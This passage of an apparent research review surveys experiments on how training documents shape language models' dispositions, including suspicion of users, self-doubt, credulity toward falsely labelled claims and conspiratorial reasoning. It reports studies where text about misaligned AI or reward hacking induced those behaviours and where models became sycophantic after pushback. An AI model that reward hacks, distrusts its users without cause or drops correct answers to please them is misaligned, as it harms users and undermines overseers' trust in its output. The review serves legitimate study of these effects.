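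Behaviour followed the dose less closely. The average transfer to a stranger was $4.38 when 1% of the documents were antisocial and $3.51 when all of them were. The dose experiment measured stated beliefs and trust-game choices, but not how the models interpreted users' requests, so it's unclear whether 130 documents would also produce the suspicion seen at full dose.

Documents about exploitative users may also mention assistants that help them, and experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that text about AI behaviour can change a model's own choices. Kumar and colleagues therefore generated a new antisocial corpus, using instructions and a filter to suppress descriptions of what assistants do. They also trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI. The table compares the models trained on these two sets of documents with the original model and the main antisocial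 one. All records cover ten exchanges.

| Measure | Original | Antisocial | Antisocial, assistant behaviour suppressed | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed claims about exploitative users | 6.7% | 97.8% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Stated trust in AI users (1–5) | 3.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.56 |
| Expected return from a stranger on $10 | $11.30 | $9.73 | $8.84 | $7.52 |
| Sent to an AI user with a generous record | $5.99 | $3.66 | $7.25 | $7.68 |
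| Sent to a person with an exploitative record | $3.93 | $0.08 | $2.09 | $0.71 |
| Sent to a device with an exploitative record | $3.64 | $7.19 | $9.35 | $1.19 |

Suppressing descriptions of assistants' behaviour left the stated beliefs and the contrast between person and device intact, so those descriptions are unlikely to be the main cause. But the model penalised AI users with a generous record less heavily, so some of the trust-game results depend on details of the corpus. The filter was also imperfect. A broader search still flagged 382 of the 12,439 documents as possibly describing assistants' behaviour.

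Text about misaligned AI hardly changed beliefs about users, but it lowered the expected return from a stranger even more than the antisocial documents had. Text about dishonest people therefore isn't the only kind that can lower expectations in this game.

To test whether gloomy text simply makes a model gloomy about everything, Kumar and colleagues generated accounts of misfortunes that nobody caused, such as a frost that kills every bud in a vineyard, and matching accounts of good luck. The model trained on misfortune read bad intent into almost none of the harmless requests and described users as manipulative in only 4% of cases. It did send a stranger less money than the original model did in that version of the game ($2.50 compared with $3.50). Gloom may partly explain the low transfers, but it doesn't explain the suspicion. This control had only one seed.

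The researchers also looked for a change of persona inside the model. The direction that separates the antisocial model's activations from the prosocial model's pointed towards roles such as saboteur, spy and hacker. But steering along the combined persona direction changed transfers by at most $0.09, while the gap between the two models without steering was $1.66. The persona direction tracks the change, but this test provides little evidence that it causes the difference in transfers.

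### The same documents in Olmo

Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter assistant. The stated beliefs replicated on two question formats, with all 240 answers endorsing the claim the models had been trained on.

The trust game results replicated only in part. Olmo sent a stranger $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training, a difference in the same direction as Qwen's. But the antisocial version expected a slightly higher return than the prosocial one ($13.20 versus $12.60). When the recipient had an exploitative record, antisocial Olmo sent $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to a device, a much smaller gap than Qwen's. Prosocial Olmo sent the device $6.50, more than antisocial Olmo did, whereas in Qwen the antisocial model sent the device more.

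In the fishery test, all 15 groups of all-prosocial Olmo models ran out of fish before the end of the year, while 6 of the 15 all-prosocial Qwen groups did not. The test is less informative for Olmo because even the original model made the fish last the year in only three of five runs.

Qwen read bad intent into 78% of harmless requests, but Kumar and colleagues don't report the same test for Olmo. The closest evidence is that antisocial Olmo described users as manipulative in 40% of cases, compared with at most 7% for the other versions. This supports the finding that such text can make a model suspicious, but the estimate of the effect's size on ordinary requests comes only from Qwen.

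### Training a model to believe it is incapable

Text can also change how much a model trusts its own answers. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. The theory holds that people's core beliefs about themselves shape their reactions, attention, explanations of events and willingness to make an effort.

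Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the view of someone who holds one of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The researchers finetuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 343 reactions per belief. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words naming the belief.

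The belief also affected kinds of response that the training hadn't covered, including how the models explained events and coped with setbacks. Each item on a questionnaire written by clinicians offered six replies, one for each belief. The models chose the reply that matched their training on 31% to 41% of items, up from an average of 17%.

Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to the questions in TruthfulQA to see whether this changed how the models handle facts. Without that option, the incapable and capable versions of a model answered almost the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both got right, the incapable versions gave "I don't know" an average probability of 10% to 20%, compared with 3% to 4% for the capable versions. Copying is unlikely to explain the difference, because the phrase occurred in only 4 of the 343 training reactions for the incapable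 belief.

This is clear evidence of a disposition, because the models differed in how readily they answered but hardly at all in their knowledge. But the comparison doesn't show how far each version had moved from the original, so part of the gap could come from the capable version becoming more confident.

The incapable versions were also 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to give up after being told that their answer to a maths problem was wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, models trained to believe they were worthless gave up more often than their "worthy" counterparts by nearly the same margin, so giving up may follow from negative beliefs about oneself in general.

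A related test measured how often models changed an answer after pushback, a behavior close to sycophancy. The incapable versions of Llama changed their answers 11 to 47 percentage points more often than the capable ones, depending on the seed. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B there was almost no difference. Self-doubt may lead to sycophancy in some models, but it evidently doesn't always do so.

These models didn't become broadly malicious, as the antisocial models did. At most 0.1% of their answers to a standard set of open-ended questions counted as misaligned. Their self-doubt is therefore easier to treat as a separate habit than the suspicion in *Social Priors*, which came with a large change in character.

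### From uniform documents to a mixed corpus

The antisocial documents describe dishonest users, but they don't need to show an assistant distrusting anyone to make a model suspicious. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports a similar effect in preliminary work. Documents that discussed a model's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward, without demonstrating it, could raise or lower that behaviour. An attribution search for distrustful writing could therefore miss a calm policy brief reporting that most users mean harm.

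Natural text is much less certain to have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues told the generating model to state the claim early, return to it and never hedge, and then to revise each document so that no reader could miss the point. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that synthetic-document finetuning often, but not always, implants what behaves like a genuine belief. Making the documents more consistent with the claim and more direct in repeating it strengthened the belief considerably, while making them more realistic mattered much less. Natural writing about AI users has little of that consistency, because a corpus that includes a report on fraud by some of a company's users will also include articles about students, nurses and programmers.

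The experiment with 1% antisocial documents doesn't settle this, because the other 99% was ordinary web text, not documents making the opposite claim. Wu and colleagues tested something closer to a conflict by replacing some of their training reactions with either neutral reactions or reactions from other negative beliefs. The reactions from other negative beliefs weakened the model's specific leaning towards the target belief by 6.2 percentage points more than the neutral ones did. A few hundred reports about dishonest users might therefore have much less effect in a corpus that also contained many reports about honest ones.

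The 1% experiment also used only about 140,000 tokens of antisocial text, whereas 1% of Olmo 3's final pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens would be 59 billion. Those 140,000 tokens came at the very end of training, when they could have an unusually large effect.

The finished models may already have had the relevant personas. When Wu and colleagues described a belief in the prompt instead of finetuning on it, they reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The models could evidently act like a self-doubting person without finetuning, so finetuning may only have made that persona the default.

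An exploratory survey by Kumar and colleagues offers limited evidence of what natural training produces. Five frontier models all described people as using AI mostly to advance their own legitimate goals. An Olmo checkpoint taken after pretraining and given some conversational training put more weight on completing tasks, while the final Olmo assistant put more on self-advancement. Post-training may therefore also shape what a model expects of its users.

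Researchers could run a stronger test by adding the prosocial versions of the matched documents to one pretraining corpus and the antisocial versions to another. Both corpora would include the same natural text about AI users, and both models would get identical post-training. Swapping documents would keep topic, genre and length nearly the same, which deleting them can't do.

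## How training text teaches a model what and whom to believe

Text about dishonest users can change what a model expects of people. Credulity might have a more ordinary origin in how training handles claims of every kind. A model might become credulous because it learns repeated claims despite the warnings around them, because the corpus gives it no basis for preferring one source to another, or because errors that agree with one another are as easy to learn as the truth.

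Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, mostly by checking whether a model comes to believe particular claims. A model has a credulous disposition only if it is also ready to believe new claims.

### Claims that carry a warning

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on documents that present an invented claim and also warn that it is false. The models' belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented less than 5% of the rise.

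*Believe It or Not* (2025) found a similar result after implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 generated documents for each. In one variant, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but hardly affected belief in plausible claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.

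Naming an obviously unreliable source didn't help either. Even when a notice said that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan", models came to believe plausible claims as before. They easily spotted the notices when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but this ability did little to limit what they learned in training.

The training penalty may explain why a model can come to believe a story that its training text labels false. Suppose a page reads, "The following story is false. In 1987 the water board covered up a poisoning." Training reduces the model's penalty for failing to predict each word, including "poisoning". The model can do this by learning that the story goes with the notice, or by learning the story as fact. Both predict the page equally well. Unless other documents show what to write about the water board when there is no notice, the penalty doesn't favour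 the first over the second.

An experiment with a different aim supports this account. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a model believe any statement placed in a marked field of its prompt, without otherwise changing its behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that were each preceded by their own false statement in that field. After training on these documents alone, the model asserted falsehoods even when the field was absent, at a rate of 0.56 with the lowest learning rate and 0.77 with the highest. They therefore added ordinary questions in which the field was missing, empty or irrelevant, together with the original model's answers. These examples encourage the model to tie the false statements to the field. Similarly, a warning may confine a claim to its context only if the training data includes the same kind of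 contrast.

Putting the denial inside the claim should work better than a notice at the top, because the denial is then part of what the model learns to predict. The evidence is thin. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) describes a side experiment in which a model was finetuned on statements that a made-up name "is" or "is not" a certain historical figure. The model had absorbed the "is" statements better when asked directly whom a name stood for, but the wording made no such difference on indirect questions, such as which country the person lived in. Even with a "not" in the middle of the sentence, the model may therefore still learn some association between the name and the figure.

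In *Believe It or Not*, an instruction to pretend was the wording that clearly prevented the model from believing a false account. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction that summarised the false account, called it false and told the model to act as if it were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model didn't believe the account. A similar instruction at the top of documents fully blocked belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge. The researchers suggest that the conversations changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The summary can't be the whole reason, because one of the notices that failed also summarised the false account.

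### The same text in a prompt

When a warning and a claim appear together in a prompt, the model can use both to compute its answer. After training, the model no longer has the documents, only the parameters they changed, so a warning that didn't affect those parameters can't help.

Sutradhar and Roger compared the effect of putting a false statement in a model's prompt with that of finetuning the model on it. When the statement was in the prompt, the original Qwen3-8B asserted it as its own knowledge on only 9% of simple questions. When it went along with a statement, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared well above their usual level when the original model processed a false statement from its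 prompt, but not in a model finetuned on documents asserting the statement.

Claims implanted by finetuning also hold up better when a model is asked to question them than claims supplied in a prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers told models that their training had included something false and to answer from common sense and first principles. Belief in the claim fell only slightly in the finetuned models but substantially in the prompted ones.

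A model can therefore discount claims from unreliable sources in its prompt but still learn such claims from its training data. The tests of source trust on finished models put the documents in the prompt, so they measure only how the model treats sources there.

If models generally learn false claims as true even when the text warns that they are false, this tendency comes from the training method and doesn't explain well why one model is more credulous than another. Corpora would differ only in which falsehoods they repeat. The effect may also be smaller in pretraining, where accurate accounts in the same corpus could provide the missing contrast with the false ones.

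### When the source makes a difference

*Believe It or Not* tested whether models, like readers who can't check a claim, are influenced by who made it. The study rewrote its training documents in four ways. One version attributed everything to well-known, credible people and institutions, another used believable invented ones, and a third removed all names and signs of authority. Belief was about the same in all three. The fourth version replaced technical language with plain language, which lowered belief on some tests, but this edit also made the documents more generic.

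In two other experiments, models did learn to favour a source. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned the largest GPT-3 base model on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained descriptions without a source, each matching one outlet's version. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 did.

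| How often the unattributed text matched TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's description |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When the more reliable outlet was right 75% of the time, the model sided with it nearly every time, as a person would if they had to bet on each case. But the test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to make models act on the more reliable outlet's description, the early results were inconclusive.

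Krasheninnikov and colleagues separated learning about a source from learning its claims. In the first stage, they finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking a made-up name to a historical figure, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random letter strings, which served as its source. The data also contained questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers always matched one source's statements (xyz was a queen) and never matched the other's.

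In the second stage, the model trained on new statements about new names from both sources, without any questions or answers that could confirm or contradict either source. Yet it later answered questions more in line with the statements from the source that had been right earlier. The result held over 20 runs with fresh random strings, so the strings' spelling can't explain it. The model had also learned to predict both sources' statements equally well, so the only difference was in how much it used them to answer questions.

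This is closer to a disposition than anything in the experiments on warnings, because it applies to claims the model hadn't seen when it learned about the source. It also depends on the data. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each source right half the time, the model no longer distinguished between them. When the sources' records were 95% consistent, the model absorbed the good source's false statements more than the bad source's true ones, even though other training text contradicted the false statements and supported the true ones. A corpus can evidently teach a model to defer to sources too little or too much.

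The preference seems to act while the model is learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations as it answered questions. In the main setup, the classifier couldn't identify which source had introduced a name, so the model probably doesn't retrieve the source and then use it to judge the statement. Gradient alignment may explain the preference. Before the second stage, the gradient of a new statement from the good source already aligned more closely with the gradients of the matching questions and answers, so a training step on the statement would also help with the questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this only a partial explanation.

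The credibility of the source made no difference in *Believe It or Not* because the tens of thousands of documents in each corpus agreed with one another, so the model never had to choose between sources. Nothing else in the finetuning data showed that distinguished institutions were right more often than obscure ones, so the model would have had to learn that in pretraining. In the other two experiments, the sources conflicted with each other or with the rest of the data, and attending to the source made some of that data easier to predict.

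The amount of text differs as well. Forty thousand documents on one claim may make a model believe it so strongly that a more credible source could add little. *Believe It or Not* therefore shows that a claim repeated that often without opposition doesn't need a credible source. It doesn't show whether credibility would decide between two accounts that appear equally often. An experiment could settle this by giving one account in half the documents and another in the rest, then swapping the credible names between them.

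It is unclear how much of this happens in pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect in a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, but it was weak. In pretrained models it first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. However, when asked directly whom a name stood for, the model did better on statements from a source it had not seen before than on those from the reliable source. This suggests that it had learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim to understand the result, and the model did better on the reliable source's statements when they merged the two training stages.

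In these experiments, a claim is confirmed when it agrees with the rest of the training data, which may itself be false. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that models could come to trust conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings in the same way, because these can seem to support one another.

### Errors that agree with one another

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch to test whether a model sorts truth from error because the truth is consistent and errors are not, as many people expect. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems. In both conditions, each problem had one correct worked solution and one wrong one, and no solution carried an author's name. The errors were random in one condition. In the other, a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem.

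Earlier work usually compared the right answer with one wrong answer. This exaggerates the preference for truth when errors take many forms. Suppose half the solutions to 7 × 8 give 56 and the other half give one of several wrong answers, each equally often. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies has no preference for truth. To score it, divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of that probability and the probability of the wrong answer or answers:

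| Number of wrong answers | Probability of 56 | Probability of each wrong answer | Score against one wrong answer | Score against all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 91% | 50% |

If a model answers 56 half the time and splits the other half evenly among ten wrong answers, 56 is ten times as likely as any one of them. It therefore wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model is wrong half the time. Krestnikov avoided this problem by adding up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced.

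When the errors in the corpus were random, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. By older methods, the correct solution had 77.6% against only the wrong solution that appeared in the corpus, and it won 87.4% of simple pairings. The models did prefer the truth, but the older methods overstated this preference, measured as distance from 50%, by a factor of three or four. When a single false rule produced the errors, the correct solution had 48.8% of the probability. This was slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were shorter, so the models had no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood.

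Another experiment shows how misleading the pairings can be. A 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairings when each type of problem had one false rule, and in 79% when there were two false rules chosen at random. The summed score stayed at 48%. Krestnikov first took the jump in the pairings as evidence that models favor truth because it is easier to compress, but withdrew that argument after introducing the summed score.

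Results for the smallest models are hard to interpret. Their summed scores against random errors fell well below 50%, but small models also give some probability to solutions that never occurred, which could hide a weak preference for truth. In a related test, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without any errors gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model.

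The contrast between random and consistent errors persisted in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. Krestnikov also tried errors that varied but that a model could predict from one digit of the problem, and the correct solution's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution was still more likely than the wrong one that the digit selected. In a 474-million-parameter model, it got 65% when compared with that solution alone. The drop may mean that the models moved towards the false system, or only that they became less sure of the right answer. Consistency alone doesn't explain the results, since the correct solution kept 55.6% under one rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation.

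When errors were consistent, their frequency strongly affected which solution models preferred. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairings, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had less influence. With four random errors for each correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still had a 36% chance of giving the correct one, although correct solutions made up only 20% of the total.

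The finding about consistent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. A hoax repeated in the same form on many sites resembles this altered text, while a rumour that changes with each telling is closer to the random errors.

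These experiments help explain why a model believes some falsehoods and not others. They don't show that a corpus of consistent errors makes a model more likely to accept a new claim, because Krestnikov tested only the kinds of problem and text in the training data. They also suggest that if a test of credulity pairs a true statement with only one version of a rumour, a model can look discerning even if it usually repeats another version.

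### Speakers who tend to be right

Models might develop general habits from particular claims by learning types of speaker. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that reliable writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that groups these writers together can infer from a prompt which group the writer belongs to, and extend that group's reliability to subjects on which the model has no direct evidence.

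Researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of Alpaca, an early open assistant, as it processed questions from TruthfulQA. The classifiers could predict from the question alone, better than chance, whether Alpaca's answer would be true. The researchers then finetuned Alpaca on true answers to four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned other facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia or search questions didn't improve it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise.

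Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from TruthfulQA's many "no" answers. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads beyond the training questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

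Another experiment changed the pretraining data itself, training four-layer models from scratch on equations that were each labelled with a letter identifying the speaker. Every arithmetic symbol had a true meaning and a false one. If a symbol's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a reliable speaker would usually write 5 for 3 and 2, and an unreliable one would write 1.

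In one corpus, speakers A and B were usually right about all four symbols and C was usually wrong. In the other, each of the three was right about two symbols, with little overlap between speakers. Both corpora also contained speakers whose equations used only three of the symbols, including G, who was usually right about all three. The models were then tested on how G would use the fourth. Models trained on the first corpus gave the true answer. Models trained on the second tended to give the false one, because the speaker most similar to G was wrong about that symbol.

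Here a change in the corpus altered how the model handled a case absent from its training data, which is the evidence needed to attribute a disposition to the corpus. The cause was whether speakers who were right on one subject were also right on others, not the number of true statements about the fourth symbol, since both corpora contained them. The setup was very different from real pretraining, though. The models were tiny, every equation named its speaker, and the reliable speakers were reliable about everything, whereas a real newspaper may be accurate about elections and careless about medicine.

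The experiments on sources and on speakers both suggest that a model can learn whom to believe if the text identifies its sources and if their past accuracy predicts their accuracy elsewhere. The model has less to learn from when developers remove information about where documents came from, or when good and bad sources are right equally often. Those conditions could plausibly cause indiscriminate trust, but nobody has varied them in a full-sized pretraining run. Another limitation is that Joshi and colleagues measured whether a model's own answers were true, and a model that usually tells the truth could still accept a forged letter.

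### Whether one false belief leads to others

Sutradhar and Roger's results are mixed on whether training a model to believe one false claim makes it less critical of others. When they applied their Jacobian lens to models finetuned on a single false claim, words such as "false" still appeared for other false claims. The models no longer doubted the claim they were trained on, but apparently they could still register that other claims were false.

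In a second test, the researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional. They scored each model by subtracting its average probability of "real" for fictional things from its average for real ones, so a model that separated them perfectly would score 1. Finetuning on one false claim lowered the score, meaning the model became worse at telling what exists from what doesn't. This could make it credulous about much more than the claim itself.

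The number of falsehoods doesn't seem to determine the damage. Sutradhar and Roger's other model trained on documents about roughly a thousand claims, most of them false, and kept most of its ability to separate real things from invented ones. Its training tied each false claim to the marked field and also included true claims and ordinary conversations. The single-claim models instead trained on 10,000 documents that all presupposed the same falsehood. The procedures differ in too many ways to show which one of these features preserved the ability.

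## Conspiratorial framing: what has been tested and what has not

A model can recite a conspiracy theory, endorse it, or reason in a conspiratorial way about something new. It recites a theory when it explains that some people think NASA faked the moon landing, and endorses it when it states as fact that NASA did. A model can learn to do either from text about the moon landing alone. It reasons in a conspiratorial way about something new when it reads about an invented ferry that sank in a storm a week before the harbour inspector retired, and concludes that the timing is no coincidence and that someone is hiding the cause. Because the ferry is invented, the model isn't repeating a story it has learned. Only this kind of reasoning shows that conspiratorial framing is a disposition, and researchers have tested it the least.

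### Theories learned from the corpus

*Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (Levy, Saxon and Wang, 2021) tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI base model, on 17 topics that attract well-known conspiracy theories. The researchers gave the model a neutral opening on each topic, such as "The Earth is", and collected 20 continuations of each. Human judges then decided whether each continuation affirmed a theory. "The Earth is flat" counted, but a sentence calling flat Earth a conspiracy theory did not. The largest of the three versions tested, with 762 million parameters, affirmed a theory in nearly 10% of its continuations, the middle version in about half that share, and the smallest, with 117 million parameters, in just over 1%.

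The share generally rose as the researchers lowered the temperature, which makes likely words even likelier, but dropped slightly when the model always chose the most likely word. To see how both can happen, suppose the official account has a probability of 0.30, the hoax 0.25 and nine other continuations 0.05 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the hoax from 25% to 36%. But if the model always picks the likeliest continuation, it never produces the hoax. The pattern suggests that GPT-2 had learned some theories well, but that other statements about the same topics were often more likely.

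It is harder to show that GPT-2 had memorised the theories. Without access to GPT-2's training data, Levy and colleagues couldn't tell whether a theory was copied, adapted from similar text or made up, so they had GPT-2 write thousands of theories and compared them with Google results. At low temperatures, the theories most predictable to the model also tended to resemble the search results most closely. But a sentence made of stock phrases is easy to predict and to find online, even if the model never trained on it. The effect of model size is also ambiguous, because a smaller model may write fewer coherent claims of any kind.

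### Agreement with general statements

Psychologists' questionnaires come closer to measuring a general habit of conspiratorial framing. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) had four open models rate 126 statements from four of these questionnaires on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average rating was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 for statements that there are no coincidences, and 2.2 for statements about UFOs and aliens.

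Corso and colleagues speculate that training targets specific, explicit beliefs more than the general mindset. They did not compare base models with finished ones to test this. One of the four models, a version of Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed, agreed more strongly with the conspiratorial statements. This is consistent with post-training suppressing agreement, but removing safeguards may also make a model more likely to agree with any statement.

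Some of the statements are also reasonable to agree with. On the claim that politicians usually hide their true motives, the models averaged 3.9 and people in an earlier survey averaged 4.05. The claim that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities is more informative. The models averaged 3.8 on it, with a margin of error of 0.5, compared with 2.88 for people.

However, Corso and colleagues asked the models to predict how a person would respond, so a high score may reflect a model's estimate of public opinion. The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Describing the respondent's age, sex, race, wealth and politics moved the scores towards the neutral 3, while listing a few conspiratorial statements as the respondent's beliefs raised the averages above 4.5. None of the statements came with evidence about a particular event, so the test can't show whether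 a model infers a plot where the evidence points to an accident.

### Rewriting and arguing on request

Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *CONSPIRED*, studied conspiratorial reasoning in longer passages. They labelled 1,974 excerpts from conspiracist articles for six traits, including extreme suspicion of official accounts, assumed bad intent and treating counter-evidence as part of the plot. They then asked six assistants to make 50 of the excerpts sound more journalistic, along with 50 claims on similar topics that fact-checkers had found false. On average, the assistants complied without objection for 40.3% of the excerpts and 19.7% of the false claims.

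Bates and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to recognise known falsehoods but not conspiratorial reasoning. However, the conspiratorial excerpts were 80 to 120 words long, while the false claims were single sentences. They argue that length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 turned down 44% of the excerpts and 48% of the claims, while DeepSeek-R1 turned down 2% of the excerpts and 48% of the claims. But models may also differ in how they respond to longer inputs.

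Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o identified the traits about equally well, but GPT-4o refused to rewrite only 6% of the excerpts. Whatever causes this gap in refusals, a model can rewrite a text without believing it, so the refusal rate is better evidence of which requests a model accepts than of how it explains events.

A model's ability to argue for a conspiracy theory on instruction also does not show that it is disposed to believe one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an assistant instructed to argue either for or against it. In the experiment using standard GPT-4o, participants' belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it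 argued against. The model had the same parameters in both conditions, and only its instructions differed.

Models differ in how readily they follow such an instruction. When Costello and colleagues allowed models to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory in 97% of conversations and GPT-5.2 in 21%. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it. In another experiment, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, which cut its effect on belief in the theory by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out accurate facts. These differences may well come from post-training, and they don't show what a model would conclude about the ferry if nobody told it which side to take.

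### Forum posts and state media as training data

A few studies have changed the training text. Kilcher's *GPT-4chan*, the documentation for a model released in 2022, describes finetuning the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Kilcher described the posts as full of "deep distrust of any information whatsoever". The documentation reports that the finetuned model significantly outperformed GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

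Kilcher publicly called the model more truthful but also admitted that the benchmark might be at fault (Fortune, 2022). The Gradient (2022) explains that all the models scored below chance on the multiple-choice version because the wrong answers are tempting misconceptions, so any damage that makes answers more random raises the score. If guessing scores 25% and the original model scores 20%, a finetuned model that guesses on half the questions and otherwise behaves as before will score 22.5%. When models write their own answers, irrelevant replies and blanket doubt can also score highly. The higher score is real, but it doesn't show that forum text made the model better at judging evidence.

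In a later experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models from scratch on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from the same 4chan board. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus, and each mixture was trained with two seeds. With 10% 4chan text, the base model's writing scored 49.5 out of 100 for toxicity on one set of prompts, compared with 41.4 without it. After preference training, the model that had trained on 4chan scored 27.5 and the one that hadn't scored 38.9. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with more toxic text in its corpus represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress later.

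This is the closest thing to a direct test, but it measured toxicity and general ability, not suspicion or conspiratorial reasoning. Toxicity and conspiratorial reasoning needn't change together, since a calmly written article can still allege a plot. The cleaned web text had been filtered for toxicity and quality, not for conspiracist writing, so even the models without 4chan posts in their training data may have learned from some.

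Researchers have studied the effect of state propaganda on models' beliefs more directly. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from six studies that government control of the media already affects models through their training data. When the researchers continued pretraining models on Chinese state-coordinated media, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government. They also found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English, but this result is only suggestive because Chinese and English training text differ in many ways. These tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete memorised phrases from state media more often.

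Propaganda makes up a much larger share of the text in some languages than in others. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models. State media, including independent public broadcasters, supplied at most about 0.6% of its English pages in any period, but 17.8% of its Uyghur pages and 7.8% of its Belarusian ones. Government-controlled outlets' share of the English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent outlets blocking web crawlers, so propaganda's share of a corpus can grow even if the amount of propaganda does not.

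Approval of one government is an attitude to a particular subject, not a general way of explaining events. State media might make a model trust that government's officials while suspecting foreign ones, and a test of favourability towards that government would not detect the suspicion. There appears to be no published experiment that pretrains matched models with and without conspiratorial text and then tests how they explain new events.

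### An experiment that would decide

Such an experiment would need to treat documents that endorse conspiracy theories separately from those that debunk them. Debunkings repeat the theories they reject, so they could teach a model caution, conspiratorial reasoning or both. A researcher could pretrain models on five versions of a corpus:

- the full corpus
- the corpus without endorsing documents
- the corpus without endorsing or debunking documents
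- the corpus without debunking documents
- the corpus without an equal amount of neutral text on the same subjects

The researcher would replace each deleted document with neutral text of the same length and subject. The version that loses only neutral text would control for the replacement. The researcher would also check a sample of the remaining documents by hand to estimate how much target text the filter missed.

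Each version of the corpus needs several training runs with different seeds. If the scores of models trained on the same version have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, then with four seeds per version, the difference between two versions' mean scores has a standard error of 3 × √(2/4), or about 2.1 points. A gap of less than about 5 points could then easily be noise.

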